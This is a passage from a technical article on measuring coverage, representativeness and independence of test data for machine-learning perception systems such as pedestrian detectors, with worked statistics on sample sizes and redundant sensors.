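Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, applied this idea to neural networks for driving and called it k-projection coverage, where k corresponds to t. In their example, engineers describe motorway images by weather (cloudy, rainy, sunny), time (day, night), lane (inner, outer), curvature (straight, left, right) and road surface (dry, wet). These give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 full combinations but only 57 pairs of values. Six photographs of the same stretch near Munich cover 6 of the 72 combinations (8.3%) and 32 of the 57 pairs (56%).

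The software also computes which additional image would raise the count of pairs the most. In this example, it is an image taken on a cloudy night on the inner lane, in a right-hand bend, on a dry surface, which would bring the count to 39. A test driver can look for those conditions, whereas another thousand kilometres of ordinary driving may mostly repeat conditions already in the data.

One of the 57 pairs, sunshine at night, is impossible, and it appears in 12 of the 72 full combinations. Coverage cannot reach 100% while these are counted. Cheng and colleagues let engineers exclude such pairs with a constraint. This is sensible, but every exclusion raises the score without adding an image. An engineer might also exclude sunshine on a wet road because it sounds contradictory, but it occurs after summer showers, when glare from the surface makes pedestrians hard to see. Exclusions therefore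 need a written reason, as do the limits of an ODD.

### Comparing training and test data

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) avoid the question of what is possible by comparing two datasets with each other. Their set-difference coverage is

SDCCₜ(test, training) = |testₜ \ trainingₜ| / |testₜ|

where the backslash means "without". The result is 0 if every combination in the test data also occurs in the training data, and 1 if none does, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) spells out. Despite the name, a higher value means less overlap.

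Suppose the training data consist of three of the images above (day, dry, walking; day, rain, running; night, dry, running), and the test data consist of two (day, dry, walking; night, rain, walking). The test images contain six pairs, three of which never occur in training: night with rain, night with walking, and rain with walking. The value is 3/6 = 0.5. In the other direction, six of the nine training pairs do not occur in the test data, so the value is 6/9 ≈ 0.67.

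Both directions are useful. Testing how the detector performs on new combinations requires a first value well above zero, while a high second value means that much of what the model learned is untested. But the measure misses conditions absent from both sets, such as unlit roads, so it can be 0 despite these gaps.

### Situation coverage for damaged and dirty cameras

Researchers at the University of York introduced situation coverage in 2015 for testing autonomous robots. It counts the situations a robot encounters in testing, such as combinations of lighting, obstacles and nearby people. Testers traditionally measure how much of a program's code their tests execute, which is of little use for a neural network.

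Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, build such grids for the camera itself. They start from a published list of 30 factors that degrade a car camera's output, keep those that alter the brightness or position of pixels, and give each factor two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. Their table has 22 factors in five groups:

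| Group | Factors | Example | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing differences | 5 | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | 4 | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | 4 | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each row of a grid then becomes part of a requirement. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians on or near it under the conditions in that row. Listing specific conditions is an improvement on the general "robustness" that engineers usually ask for. However, the work is a position paper and does not test a detector.

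Shahbeigi and colleagues reduce the 144 possible combinations of usage states to 108 by removing contradictory ones. Their rule for removing them is hard to reconstruct, so another team could easily arrive at a different total for measuring coverage. For example, they list scratches as occurring together with obstructions, yet one of the few rows they print has a scratched lens and no obstruction.

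The five grids have just 252 cells in all because Shahbeigi and colleagues combine factors only within a group. Combining all five groups would give about 80 million cells. The grids omit combinations across groups, such as a dirty lens (usage) facing a sun low enough to saturate the sensor (environment), and a detector that tolerates either condition alone may fail when they occur together. Pair coverage is a compromise, since the 22 factors have 1,288 pairs of states, including all those between groups.

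### Coverage without cells

Geometric measures do not require anyone to cut a factor into values. They treat each record as a point and ask how much of the permitted space the points fill. Stefani and colleagues review three of them, which are easiest to understand with a single factor, such as rain from 0 to 2.5 mm/h:

| Measure | Formula | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Size of the region enclosed by the records / size of the ODD | Images at 0 and 2.5 mm/h give 100% | A thousand images in between add nothing |
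| Spheres | Number of records × size of one sphere / size of the ODD | If each image claims 0.5 mm/h on either side, images at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 give 3.0/2.5 = 120% | Overlaps count twice; the true figure is 48% |
| Density | Share of the ODD where the estimated density of records exceeds a limit | Shows that heavier rain is thinly covered | Depends on the limit and on how far each record's influence extends |

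The hull also becomes hard to compute with many factors. The density approach scales better and shows where the gaps are.

For images, testers can apply such measures to features, the numbers that a neural network's inner layers compute from a picture. This avoids the difficulty of listing factors. One version treats each neuron as either on or off and counts the on/off combinations observed for every pair of neurons. With 100 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs with four possible combinations each, so coverage is the number of observed combinations divided by 19,800.

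In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tested a network that recognises stop signs by altering images until every combination of two neurons had occurred. The network missed 3.33% of the stop signs in the original images and 98.33% in the altered ones. The altered images may not resemble anything a camera would record, so these failures may not occur in real use.

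A more basic problem is that the network's features describe only what the network responds to. Suppose a detector computes almost the same features for a parked van with and without a person in dark clothes in front of it. The image with the person then lies among thousands of van images, in a region that looks densely covered, and the detector will miss the person. Features from a different network may separate the two images, but only if that network is more sensitive to people in dark clothes. The features also change whenever developers retrain the model, so the coverage of an unchanged test set can rise or fall between versions.

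### The probability of meeting a new kind

A grid shows which cells are empty but not how often a car will end up in one. The Good-Turing estimate supplies that number. If testers sort n independent encounters into kinds, and f₁ kinds occur exactly once, then

P(the next encounter is of a kind never seen) ≈ f₁ / n

If a record of 10,000 encounters with pedestrians includes 12 kinds seen exactly once, the estimated probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The reason is that if one encounter is removed at random, there is a 12 in 10,000 chance that the other 9,999 include none of its kind.

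Alan Turing devised the estimate while breaking the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) reports that Turing had a simple justification for it, which Good later forgot.

With only 12 such kinds, the estimate is rough. Chang and colleagues give an approximate 95% interval, which here is

(12 ± 1.96 × √(12 + 2f₂)) / 10,000

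where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If there are six of these, the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.22%. For very small counts they switch to another formula, and if no kind occurs exactly once, its upper limit is still 0.037%. An estimate of zero therefore does not mean that the list of kinds is complete.

A kind with one recorded example is hardly better known than a kind with none. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore estimate the total probability of all kinds with fewer than some minimum number of examples, such as five. This follows from Turing's general formula, by which kinds seen exactly r times have a total probability of about (r + 1) × f₍ᵣ₊₁₎ / n. Suppose 12 kinds occur once, six twice, five three times, four four times and three five times. Then

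(1 × 12 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 4 + 5 × 3) / 10,000 = 0.70%

so about one encounter in 140 is of a kind with fewer than five examples. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians of the well-recorded kinds and, at worst, everyone else, its overall miss rate is at most about 2.7%.

Pal and colleagues applied their measure to wrist-worn motion sensors and to 275 hospital admissions. In both, about 95% of the probability lay in sparse kinds, those with fewer than five examples. This figure depends on how finely they divided the data. They divided one public motion dataset into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, and then into 78 that also included intensity. The share in sparse kinds rose each time, although the data stayed the same. The Good-Turing estimate reaches 100% when the kinds are so narrow that every encounter is unique, and drops to zero when there is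 a single kind, "pedestrian". Because Pal and colleagues computed their results from observed frequencies, which give unseen kinds a probability of zero, their 95% is the share of recorded examples that belong to sparse kinds.

The independence assumption is easy to violate with video. If a person on stilts walks past the car and the camera records 30 frames, a tester who counts frames will record that kind of pedestrian as seen 30 times instead of once, and the estimate of unseen kinds will be too low. Testers should count encounters instead, though even these are not fully independent if the fleet drives the same route every day. The estimate also applies only to the process that produced the records, so an estimate from ten thousand encounters during office hours does not cover the kinds of people who walk home from a bar.

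No method works for every possible distribution. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator's relative error is guaranteed to shrink to zero as data accumulate. Driving may be a difficult case. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if dangerous surprises have a heavy tail, meaning a great many kinds that are each very rare, finding enough of them before deployment may be unaffordable.

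Software testers also use the estimate to put an upper limit on the risk of remaining errors. *STADS* (2018) treats the behaviours of a program as species that tests discover. If no test has exposed an error so far, the first error would be a new species, so the chance that the next test exposes an error is at most the chance that it discovers a new species (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). The estimate gives no such limit for a pedestrian detector, because the detector also misses people of familiar kinds. The 0.12% is an estimate of how often the car will meet something new, and the miss rate may be far higher.

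### MLEAP's comparison on aviation data

The broadest trial of such measures is MLEAP, a two-year project for EASA that ended in May 2024. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out with EU funding. For the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), they reviewed more than 80 publications on data quality, tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets and then on larger ones, and finally applied them to three aviation tasks:

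| Task | Data | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control | Speech in several accents, including French and Chinese | At most 10% of words wrong |
| Finding damage on aircraft | Images of dents and lightning strikes | 95% accuracy |
| Collision avoidance for drones | Tables of numbers | Reproduce the existing tables completely |

The methods on the final list were off-the-shelf tools, principal component analysis, graph-based analysis, entropy, neuron coverage, feature-space characterisation and a risk-based approach. Principal component analysis condenses many features into the few directions along which the data vary most. Feature-space characterisation checks, among other things, whether the test data lie near the centre of each class or near the boundaries between classes, where mistakes are more likely.

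Entropy measures how evenly data are spread over categories. It is defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the data in each category. A dataset with equal numbers of day and night images has an entropy of 1 bit, while one with 95% day images has an entropy of 0.29 bits. Evenly spread data can still miss some conditions. The first dataset would still have the maximum entropy if all its night images came from lit streets.

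The consortium identified more than 15 influences on completeness and representativeness, such as the number of dimensions in the data and the way developers sample them, but no method could isolate even a few of these. Almost no tools are designed to measure completeness or representativeness, so the consortium adapted tools made for other purposes. An expert had to interpret every result. The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but the features computed from speech did not. The consortium dismissed few methods outright and concluded that none is sufficient alone.

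It also argued that better software will not solve the whole problem, because an objective estimate of completeness requires knowing the full extent of what could occur. The drone task comes close to meeting this requirement because the existing tables list the inputs, but no such table exists for streets. The consortium therefore recommends using the ODD to specify in advance what the data should contain, and using the trained model's errors afterwards to find what is missing. Two years later, Stefani and colleagues still found no published process that satisfies both of EASA's requirements.

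### What public driving datasets contain

Computing coverage requires a dataset that lists the conditions of each recording. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) examines how much of this information public driving, truck and rail datasets include. Most specify the vehicle and its sensors and label other road users well, but they rarely give the exact weather or mark roadworks and other temporary changes.

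Researchers can recover some of this information. If a dataset includes positions, they can look up the road layout in OpenStreetMap and estimate the weather with Open-Meteo, an online weather service. But the map may be out of date, and Open-Meteo takes past weather from models, so its data may indicate a dry hour when it rained on the camera. No comparable source exists for roadworks, so even if a dataset contains hundreds of construction sites, its users cannot compute how well it covers roadworks without labelling the images again.

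Kroth and colleagues also found entire conditions missing. No large public dataset had been recorded from a city bus. Low bridges, underpasses and overhanging branches, which matter a great deal for lorries, hardly appear in current perception datasets. This is because most datasets come from passenger cars, whose drivers don't need to notice a low bridge.

*Domain-centric ADAS datasets* (Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, 2023) examined six large driving datasets with a specific task in mind, braking for a stationary obstacle. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and with no reaction time, a car needs 93 metres to stop from 130 km/h, 55 metres from 100 km/h and 14 metres from 50 km/h. Most of the datasets had too few labelled objects at long distances. In the Waymo dataset, the lidar range ends at 75 metres, well short of the 93 metres needed to stop from 130 km/h.

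Whether this is a gap depends on the ODD. Four of the six datasets contain only urban driving, and a car travelling at 50 km/h in a city does not need labels at 93 metres to brake in time. KITTI's restriction to sunny and cloudy daytime scenes is harder to justify. It covers only two of the five possible pairs of weather and time of day in the motorway example.

Diviš and colleagues compared the datasets with uniform distributions, which can make normal driving look like a defect in the data. For example, they found that 99.8% of objects appear in the lower half of the image, but that is where a forward-facing camera sees other road users, and most will appear there in use too. Their finding that 9.55% of nuScenes consists of nearly static sequences, such as waiting at a junction, is more useful, because these sequences add images without adding conditions.

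### A cell with one image, and a grid without fog

A cell counts as covered whether it contains one image or 10,000. If a detector misses 25% of the pedestrians in a cell, a single image has a 25% chance of revealing a miss, while 11 images of different people have a 96% chance of revealing at least one. Sahu and Carlan note this limitation and suggest also checking the number of images for each scenario. The crowded scenes in Salay and colleagues' lidar study would also count as covered, although they had far too few frames.

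A missing factor does more damage, because adding images will not reveal it. Sahu and Carlan examined RailSem19, a set of 8,500 images from trains and trams, as test data for a network that marks the track. The images covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels (99.7%), but the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the network's average intersection over union fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

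The coverage figure did not reveal this gap. Sahu and Carlan found it because they thought of fog. Likewise, covering every combination of road, light and distance would not have revealed SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover. The second is how much of the recorded driving the catalogue of scenarios covers, which provides a partial check for gaps. If 3% of the recordings fit none of the categories, the catalogue is incomplete, and someone can look at those recordings to find out why. This works for unusual events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, but it would not have worked for the construction worker, who fits the category "pedestrian crosses the road".

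### Does higher coverage find more failures?

There is some evidence that a dataset's coverage is related to how well a model performs. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* reports that in an earlier study, datasets with greater coverage produced better models. Lanus and colleagues used their set-difference measure to predict how well models perform on new data. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) improves on these count-based predictions with a learned measure of similarity. Datasets with greater coverage are often larger, so a fair comparison needs datasets of equal size.

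Other results show that uncovered conditions are often difficult, as the hazards in Zendel and colleagues' stereo trial were. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow, which the traffic sign data lacked, the share of missed stop signs rose from 3.33% to 32.6%. However, they added it to existing images, and almost any damage to an image makes recognition harder. When they added plain sensor noise to the railway images, the score fell below 5%, much further than with fog. These experiments show that specific conditions are worth testing, but not that a test set with 95% pair coverage finds more failures than an equally large one with 85%.

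A test set chosen for coverage also gives a distorted average. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) compares two-, three- and four-way selections with random sampling for an object detector, to show the errors that can arise when testers calculate pass rates from such selections. In the earlier example, a selection that weights day and night equally gives a miss rate of 4.5% instead of 3.1%. It is better at exposing the weakness at night, but testers have to reweight the result before using it to estimate the overall rate.

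## Representative and independent test data, and how much is needed

A dataset is representative if conditions occur in it as often as they will in use. Conditions that are rare on the road are therefore rare in the data, so a representative dataset may contain too few examples of some of them.

### A balanced test set and a random one

Suppose engineers build two test sets for the pedestrian detector, each with 3,000 pedestrians. For the balanced set, they collect 1,000 pedestrians by day, 1,000 on dry nights and 1,000 on rainy nights. For the random set, they draw 3,000 at random from all the pedestrians their fleet has encountered. As in the earlier example, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night, but the night figure now splits into 7% on dry nights and 27% on rainy ones. All numbers are invented.

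| | Day | Dry night | Rainy night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pedestrians in use | 70% | 28.5% | 1.5% | 100% |
| True miss rate | 1% | 7% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Balanced set: expected misses | 10 of 1,000 | 70 of 1,000 | 270 of 1,000 | 350 of 3,000 (11.7%) |
| Random set: expected misses | 21 of 2,100 | 60 of 855 | 12 of 45 | 93 of 3,000 (3.1%) |

The random set shows how often the detector will miss a pedestrian in use, provided the fleet drives where and when customers will. Its miss rate of 3.1% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. It is almost useless for rainy nights, because it includes only 45 pedestrians in those conditions and their miss rate is 27%, plus or minus 13 points. The balanced set narrows that margin to less than 3 points and so shows clearly that the detector does worse on rainy nights, but its raw miss rate of 11.7% is nearly four times the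 rate in use.

Abrecht and colleagues note that random sampling is not always suitable, for example when testers want to know how one factor affects a model. They add that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent, milder one. Including only 45 pedestrians on rainy nights in a test set because the condition is uncommon amounts to treating it as unimportant.

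Engineers can answer both questions with stratified sampling. They divide the fleet's encounters into conditions, draw at random within each, and weight each miss rate by that condition's share in use, as in the earlier reweighting formula. For the balanced set, the weighted average is 0.7 × 1% + 0.285 × 7% + 0.015 × 27% = 3.1%, again with a margin of about 0.6 points. In this example, the balanced set gives a much more precise figure for rainy nights with almost no loss of precision in the average. (If only the average mattered, a split of roughly 1,400, 1,460 and 140 pedestrians would reduce the margin to about 0.5 points.) Importance sampling applies the same idea to simulated scenes.

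Sampling within each condition still has to be random. A crew could fill the rainy-night quota by filming colleagues under a sprinkler on a test track, but the measured miss rate would then apply only to the track and not to real rainy nights on the road.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

Engineers can try to copy the distribution of an existing dataset and still produce a different distribution. The best-documented case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used as a standard test for image classifiers since 2012. By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same test images for years, and many suspected that high scores were no longer a good guide to accuracy on other images.

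Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked which ones matched a label such as "goldfish". At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is called its selection frequency. For every label, the researchers then chose ten new images whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the original images.

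Every classifier did worse on the 10,000 new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues considered three causes:

- **Chance.** With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most one point, so chance could not explain the fall.
- **Adaptation to the old test set.** This should have hurt the newest classifiers most, since they came out of the longest tuning. But the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones.
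- **A difference between the two sets of images.** This was the explanation left over.

They supported it by building two more test sets from the same candidates. When they took only the images that workers had picked most often, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. It was 3.2 points lower when they required a minimum selection frequency of 0.7, and 11.8 points lower on the set with matched frequencies. The labels were correct in all three sets. They concluded that classifiers could not cope with slightly harder images.

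The matched images should have been slightly easier than the originals, because their average selection frequency was 0.73 rather than 0.71.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the reason in the selection step and explain it with two piles of coins. One pile holds trick coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Someone tosses every fair coin ten times and keeps the few that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as the trick coins, but each has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss.

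A score based on ten workers' votes is about as noisy as the result of ten coin tosses. Most Flickr candidates matched their labels less well than ImageNet's images, which had already been filtered. A candidate that eight out of ten workers picked was therefore more likely to owe its score to luck than an ImageNet image with the same score. In a simplified model that Engstrom and colleagues use as an illustration, ten votes per image produce a set made up of 71% images the researchers wanted and 29% unfiltered candidates. With 40 votes, the unfiltered share falls to 9%, but no finite number of votes removes it entirely.

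Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 fresh votes for each image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was harder after all. After correcting for this, they could not account for 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop. Using the same classifier answers as before, they therefore attributed about 70% of what had looked like a failure to generalise to a test set that was harder than its makers intended.

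The cause of the rest of the gap is still disputed. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute it to images that show several objects, because the usual score accepts only one label. They count such images as 48% of the new set and 16% of the old one, and when they accept any valid label, the gap narrows to between 0 and 11 points. However, the two percentages come from different relabelling projects. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since relabelled the old set and found several valid labels in 33.3% of its images, about twice the share that Anzaku and colleagues used. Part of the difference between 48% and 16% therefore probably reflects how thoroughly the annotators looked for additional labels.

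Developers of a pedestrian detector would repeat the mistake if they matched a new test set to an old one using a noisy score, such as two annotators' ratings of how visible each person is. They can check for it by collecting new ratings after the selection, because the two sets will always appear to match on the ratings used to select the images.

### Frames and streets that training and test data share

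Even if no test image appears in the training set, a model can score well by memorizing similar training images. Willers and colleagues say this happens with driving data because consecutive frames look almost the same and cars record the same places several times.

Splitting video at random, frame by frame, is the worst case for independence. If 80% of frames go to training and 20% to testing, a test frame has a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. Keeping each drive in one set prevents this, but the same places can still appear in both sets if several drives pass through them. Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, avoids this by assigning each city to a single set, as Abrecht and colleagues mention.

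The public dataset nuScenes puts each drive in either the training or the test data, but drives in both can cover the same streets. Its 1,000 drives through Boston and Singapore cover only about five square kilometres. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues (2023) studied how this overlap affects online mapping, in which a model draws the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car from sensor data, without a stored map. They measured how many test locations lay within 5 metres of a training location, then split the data so that training and test locations were in separate areas, and retrained the models. Scores are average precision, averaged over the kinds of map element, from 0 to 100.

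| | Original split | Separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes: validation samples within 5 m of a training sample | 79.4% | 0.9% |
| nuScenes: test samples within 5 m of a training sample | 85.5% | 1.1% |
| nuScenes: score of the model MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| Argoverse 2, a larger dataset: validation samples within 5 m | 45.0% | 0% |
| Argoverse 2: score of MapTRv2 | 65.3 | 55.2 |

The models had partly memorised the map, and one drew a side road that none of the car's cameras could see. In another experiment, Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points on the separate areas.

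The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so a developer who only wanted the best one would usually have chosen correctly. Conclusions about design were less robust. Training a model to also estimate depth had appeared to help on the original split but made no significant difference on the new one.

Retraining on other streets changes the training data as well as the test data, which might explain some of the drop. *AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring a single trained model on separate parts of the original validation data. The model scored 87.2 in areas that the training data covered and 54.0 outside them. Of the 6,019 samples, 5,295 were in covered areas, so the overall score of 84.4 barely reflected the weakness elsewhere. The gap is probably larger than for an ordinary model, because this one also receives an aerial photograph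 of the location, and the photograph is the same in training and testing.

Researchers have only partly corrected the benchmark. *MapLightning* (2026) uses the split by Lilja and colleagues as its default, while *ReSMap* (2026) still includes a score of 84.9 on the original split for comparison with older work. Newer datasets can avoid the problem from the start. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues published recordings from three German cities in the driving dataset KITScenes, but kept back their maps of a fourth, Stuttgart, for future tests (*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

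Whether it is a flaw for training and test data to share streets depends on the claim being tested. A robotaxi that operates in only one district will drive on the streets it was trained on, so it is right to test it on those streets on a later day. The score becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict performance in a new town.

For object detection, MapLightning keeps the original nuScenes split, on the grounds that geographic overlap between training and test data matters less for moving objects. This is plausible for missed pedestrians, since different people will be crossing the road on another day. It is less convincing for false alarms, because the detector may have learned in training that the upright shape on a certain corner is a post, not a pedestrian.

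### Separating the wrong thing

Test data can be separate from training data in one respect and still overlap with it in another. A leading benchmark for photo geolocation models, which estimate where a picture was taken, keeps test images at least one kilometre from all training images. Yet Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that 98% of its test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the training data. A photographer's pictures tend to share a camera, habits and a region, so a model can find the place by recognising the photographer.

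When Jiang and colleagues separated the photographers in the training data from those in the test data, three models lost 27 to 39 percentage points of accuracy in naming the country. Removing the same number of training images at random changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the smaller training set does not explain the loss. This time the ranking changed, and the previous leader fell to fourth place, behind two general-purpose models that had not used the benchmark's training data.

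In driving-fleet data, there are equivalents of the photographer, such as the vehicle, its camera and the route. Developers therefore have to decide what must be new in the test data. To support a claim that the detector will work in other cars, they need to test it on data from cars that contributed no training data. The developers of SMIRK applied the same reasoning to people by using each human figure in only one stage of development.

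Developers may not be able to keep test data separate from the training data of large pretrained models. According to *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), the developers of CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and text from the internet, found that up to 21.5% of the images in some test sets overlapped with its training data. For its open counterpart, OpenCLIP, the estimates were 1% to 5%. Model developers have often concluded that such overlap barely affects their scores, but they were assessing their own models. Test data recorded after the model's training ended avoids this overlap.

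### One test set, many attempts

A test set also loses its independence when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose they test 20 versions of a detector on the same 1,000 pedestrians and report the best result. If each version has a true miss rate of 2% and the versions err independently, the best will show a miss rate of about 1.2% on average, purely by chance. Real versions of the same detector make similar errors, which reduces the effect.

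Withholding the test images does not fully prevent developers from fitting a model to them, because every score reveals a little about the test set, as Abrecht and colleagues point out. When Recht and colleagues replicated the ImageNet test set, they found that ten years of repeated testing had not spoiled the ranking of models, but they could not rule out that it had raised all scores by a similar amount. Such a rise would not matter in a competition, but it matters in a safety case, which compares the miss rate with a fixed limit. The safest arrangement is a final test by a separate company, as for SMIRK.

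### How many trials a bound requires

Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in n independent trials. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero. The chance of a run without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 / n

A bound of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate requires about 30,000 trials if there are no misses, about 47,000 if there is one, and about 63,000 if there are two.

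A detector needs a true miss rate far below the limit to pass such a test reliably. A detector with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss. For an 80% chance, it needs a true miss rate of about 1 in 134,000. The rule applies to each claim separately, so showing the same bound in each of ten conditions takes 300,000 trials in total.

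Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated what this means for fatal accidents. German traffic in 2019 had about one death per 250 million kilometres. Their most favourable case runs as follows:

1. One image every 10 metres gives 25 billion images per death.
2. The factor of 3 for a 95% bound raises this to 75 billion.
3. Requiring the machine to be ten times as safe as people raises it to 750 billion.
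4. Allowing perception errors to cause only half of the remaining deaths raises it to 1.5 trillion.

Labelling these images at five minutes each and the German minimum wage would cost over a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual output. Under less favourable assumptions, 23,000 trillion images would be needed.

Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that several of these factors are guesses, and most of the cost comes from labelling every image. A company can count crashes without labelling anything. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet causes no more deaths than German traffic did in 2019, it would need about 750 million kilometres without a fatal crash. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles (436 million kilometres), more than half that distance, so such a count is now feasible for whole cars already in service.

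### Thirty thousand frames from a hundred drives

The 3/n rule counts independent trials, and frames from the same drive are not independent. If rain on the windscreen hides one pedestrian, it will probably hide the next one too. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people per household. They divide the number of observations by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

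Here m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation between the results of any two observations in the same group. Suppose 30,000 frames come from 100 drives of 300 frames each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, so the frames count as about 970 independent trials. If the detector misses nobody, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1 in 320, instead of the 1 in 10,000 it would be if all the frames were independent.

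| Correlation within a drive | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Bound if there are no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 7,500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 970 | 1 in 320 |
| 0.5 | 150.5 | 200 | 1 in 66 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 1 in 33 |

These figures are approximations. The formula assumes that all drives are equally long and that any two frames in a drive are equally correlated, although neighbouring frames are surely more alike than frames ten minutes apart. It also describes the variance of an average, so applying it to a bound based on zero misses is only a rule of thumb. If there are no misses, testers cannot estimate ρ from the test data and have to take it from earlier versions of the detector or assume a value. A cruder method avoids ρ by treating each drive as one trial. If a hundred drives contain no misses, testers can then conclude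 with 95% confidence that at most 3% of drives contain a miss.

By the same formula, spreading frames over more drives raises the equivalent number of trials more than taking extra frames from each drive. Ten times as many frames from the same 100 drives would raise it only from 970 to 997, and it could never exceed 1,000 (the number of drives divided by ρ), however many frames were added. If the original 30,000 frames came from 3,000 drives, with ten frames each, they would count as about 15,800 trials.

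The effect is just as large in real data. Jiang and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole photographers instead of single images. One model lost 26.6 points of accuracy, with a 95% interval from 22.8 to 30.4. If all 126,972 test images had been independent, the margin of error would have been at most half a point instead of almost four. For this comparison, the test images carried about as much information as 2,000 independent images, or fewer.

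Drives can in turn be grouped by street, season or vehicle, and the relevant grouping depends on the claim. For the claim that SMIRK's detector can detect people who were not in its training data, the final test has a sample size of three, because its images show only three human figures.

### Do redundant channels reduce the amount of data?

Many cars have a camera, radar and lidar, each of which could detect a pedestrian alone. If the car overlooks someone only when two channels both miss, and their misses are independent, the miss rates multiply. Two channels that each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 would both miss only 1 in 100 million. Testing that figure directly takes 300 million trials, while testing each channel separately takes about 37,000. (This is slightly more than 30,000 because both bounds have to hold at once.)

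Gottschalk and colleagues examined what happens if the misses are not independent. For two channels with the same miss rate p, the rate at which both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is now the correlation between the channels' misses. With p at 1 in 10,000, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the joint rate from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in a million. In their calculation for German traffic, two independent channels reduce the 1.5 trillion images to 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 the number is 37 billion.

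The tester would therefore have to prove that the correlation is no larger than p. A correlation estimated from n trials has a standard error of about 1/√n. For a one-sided 95% bound, 1.645/√n must not exceed p, so n must be at least 2.7/p². Testing the joint miss rate directly takes 3/p² trials, which is nearly the same number. Gottschalk and colleagues' formula is rough for events this rare, but a simpler argument supports the same conclusion. To show that two channels hardly ever miss the same person, the tester has to look for joint misses, which are the events the direct test counts.

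Measured correlations are far above 0.01. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or tiny colour pictures, and the correlation between their errors was 0.57 to 0.74. Varying the network design had almost no effect. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for the letters. Showing them an object from different sides, to imitate different sensors, lowered it more, but not enough. A special training method reduced the correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse.

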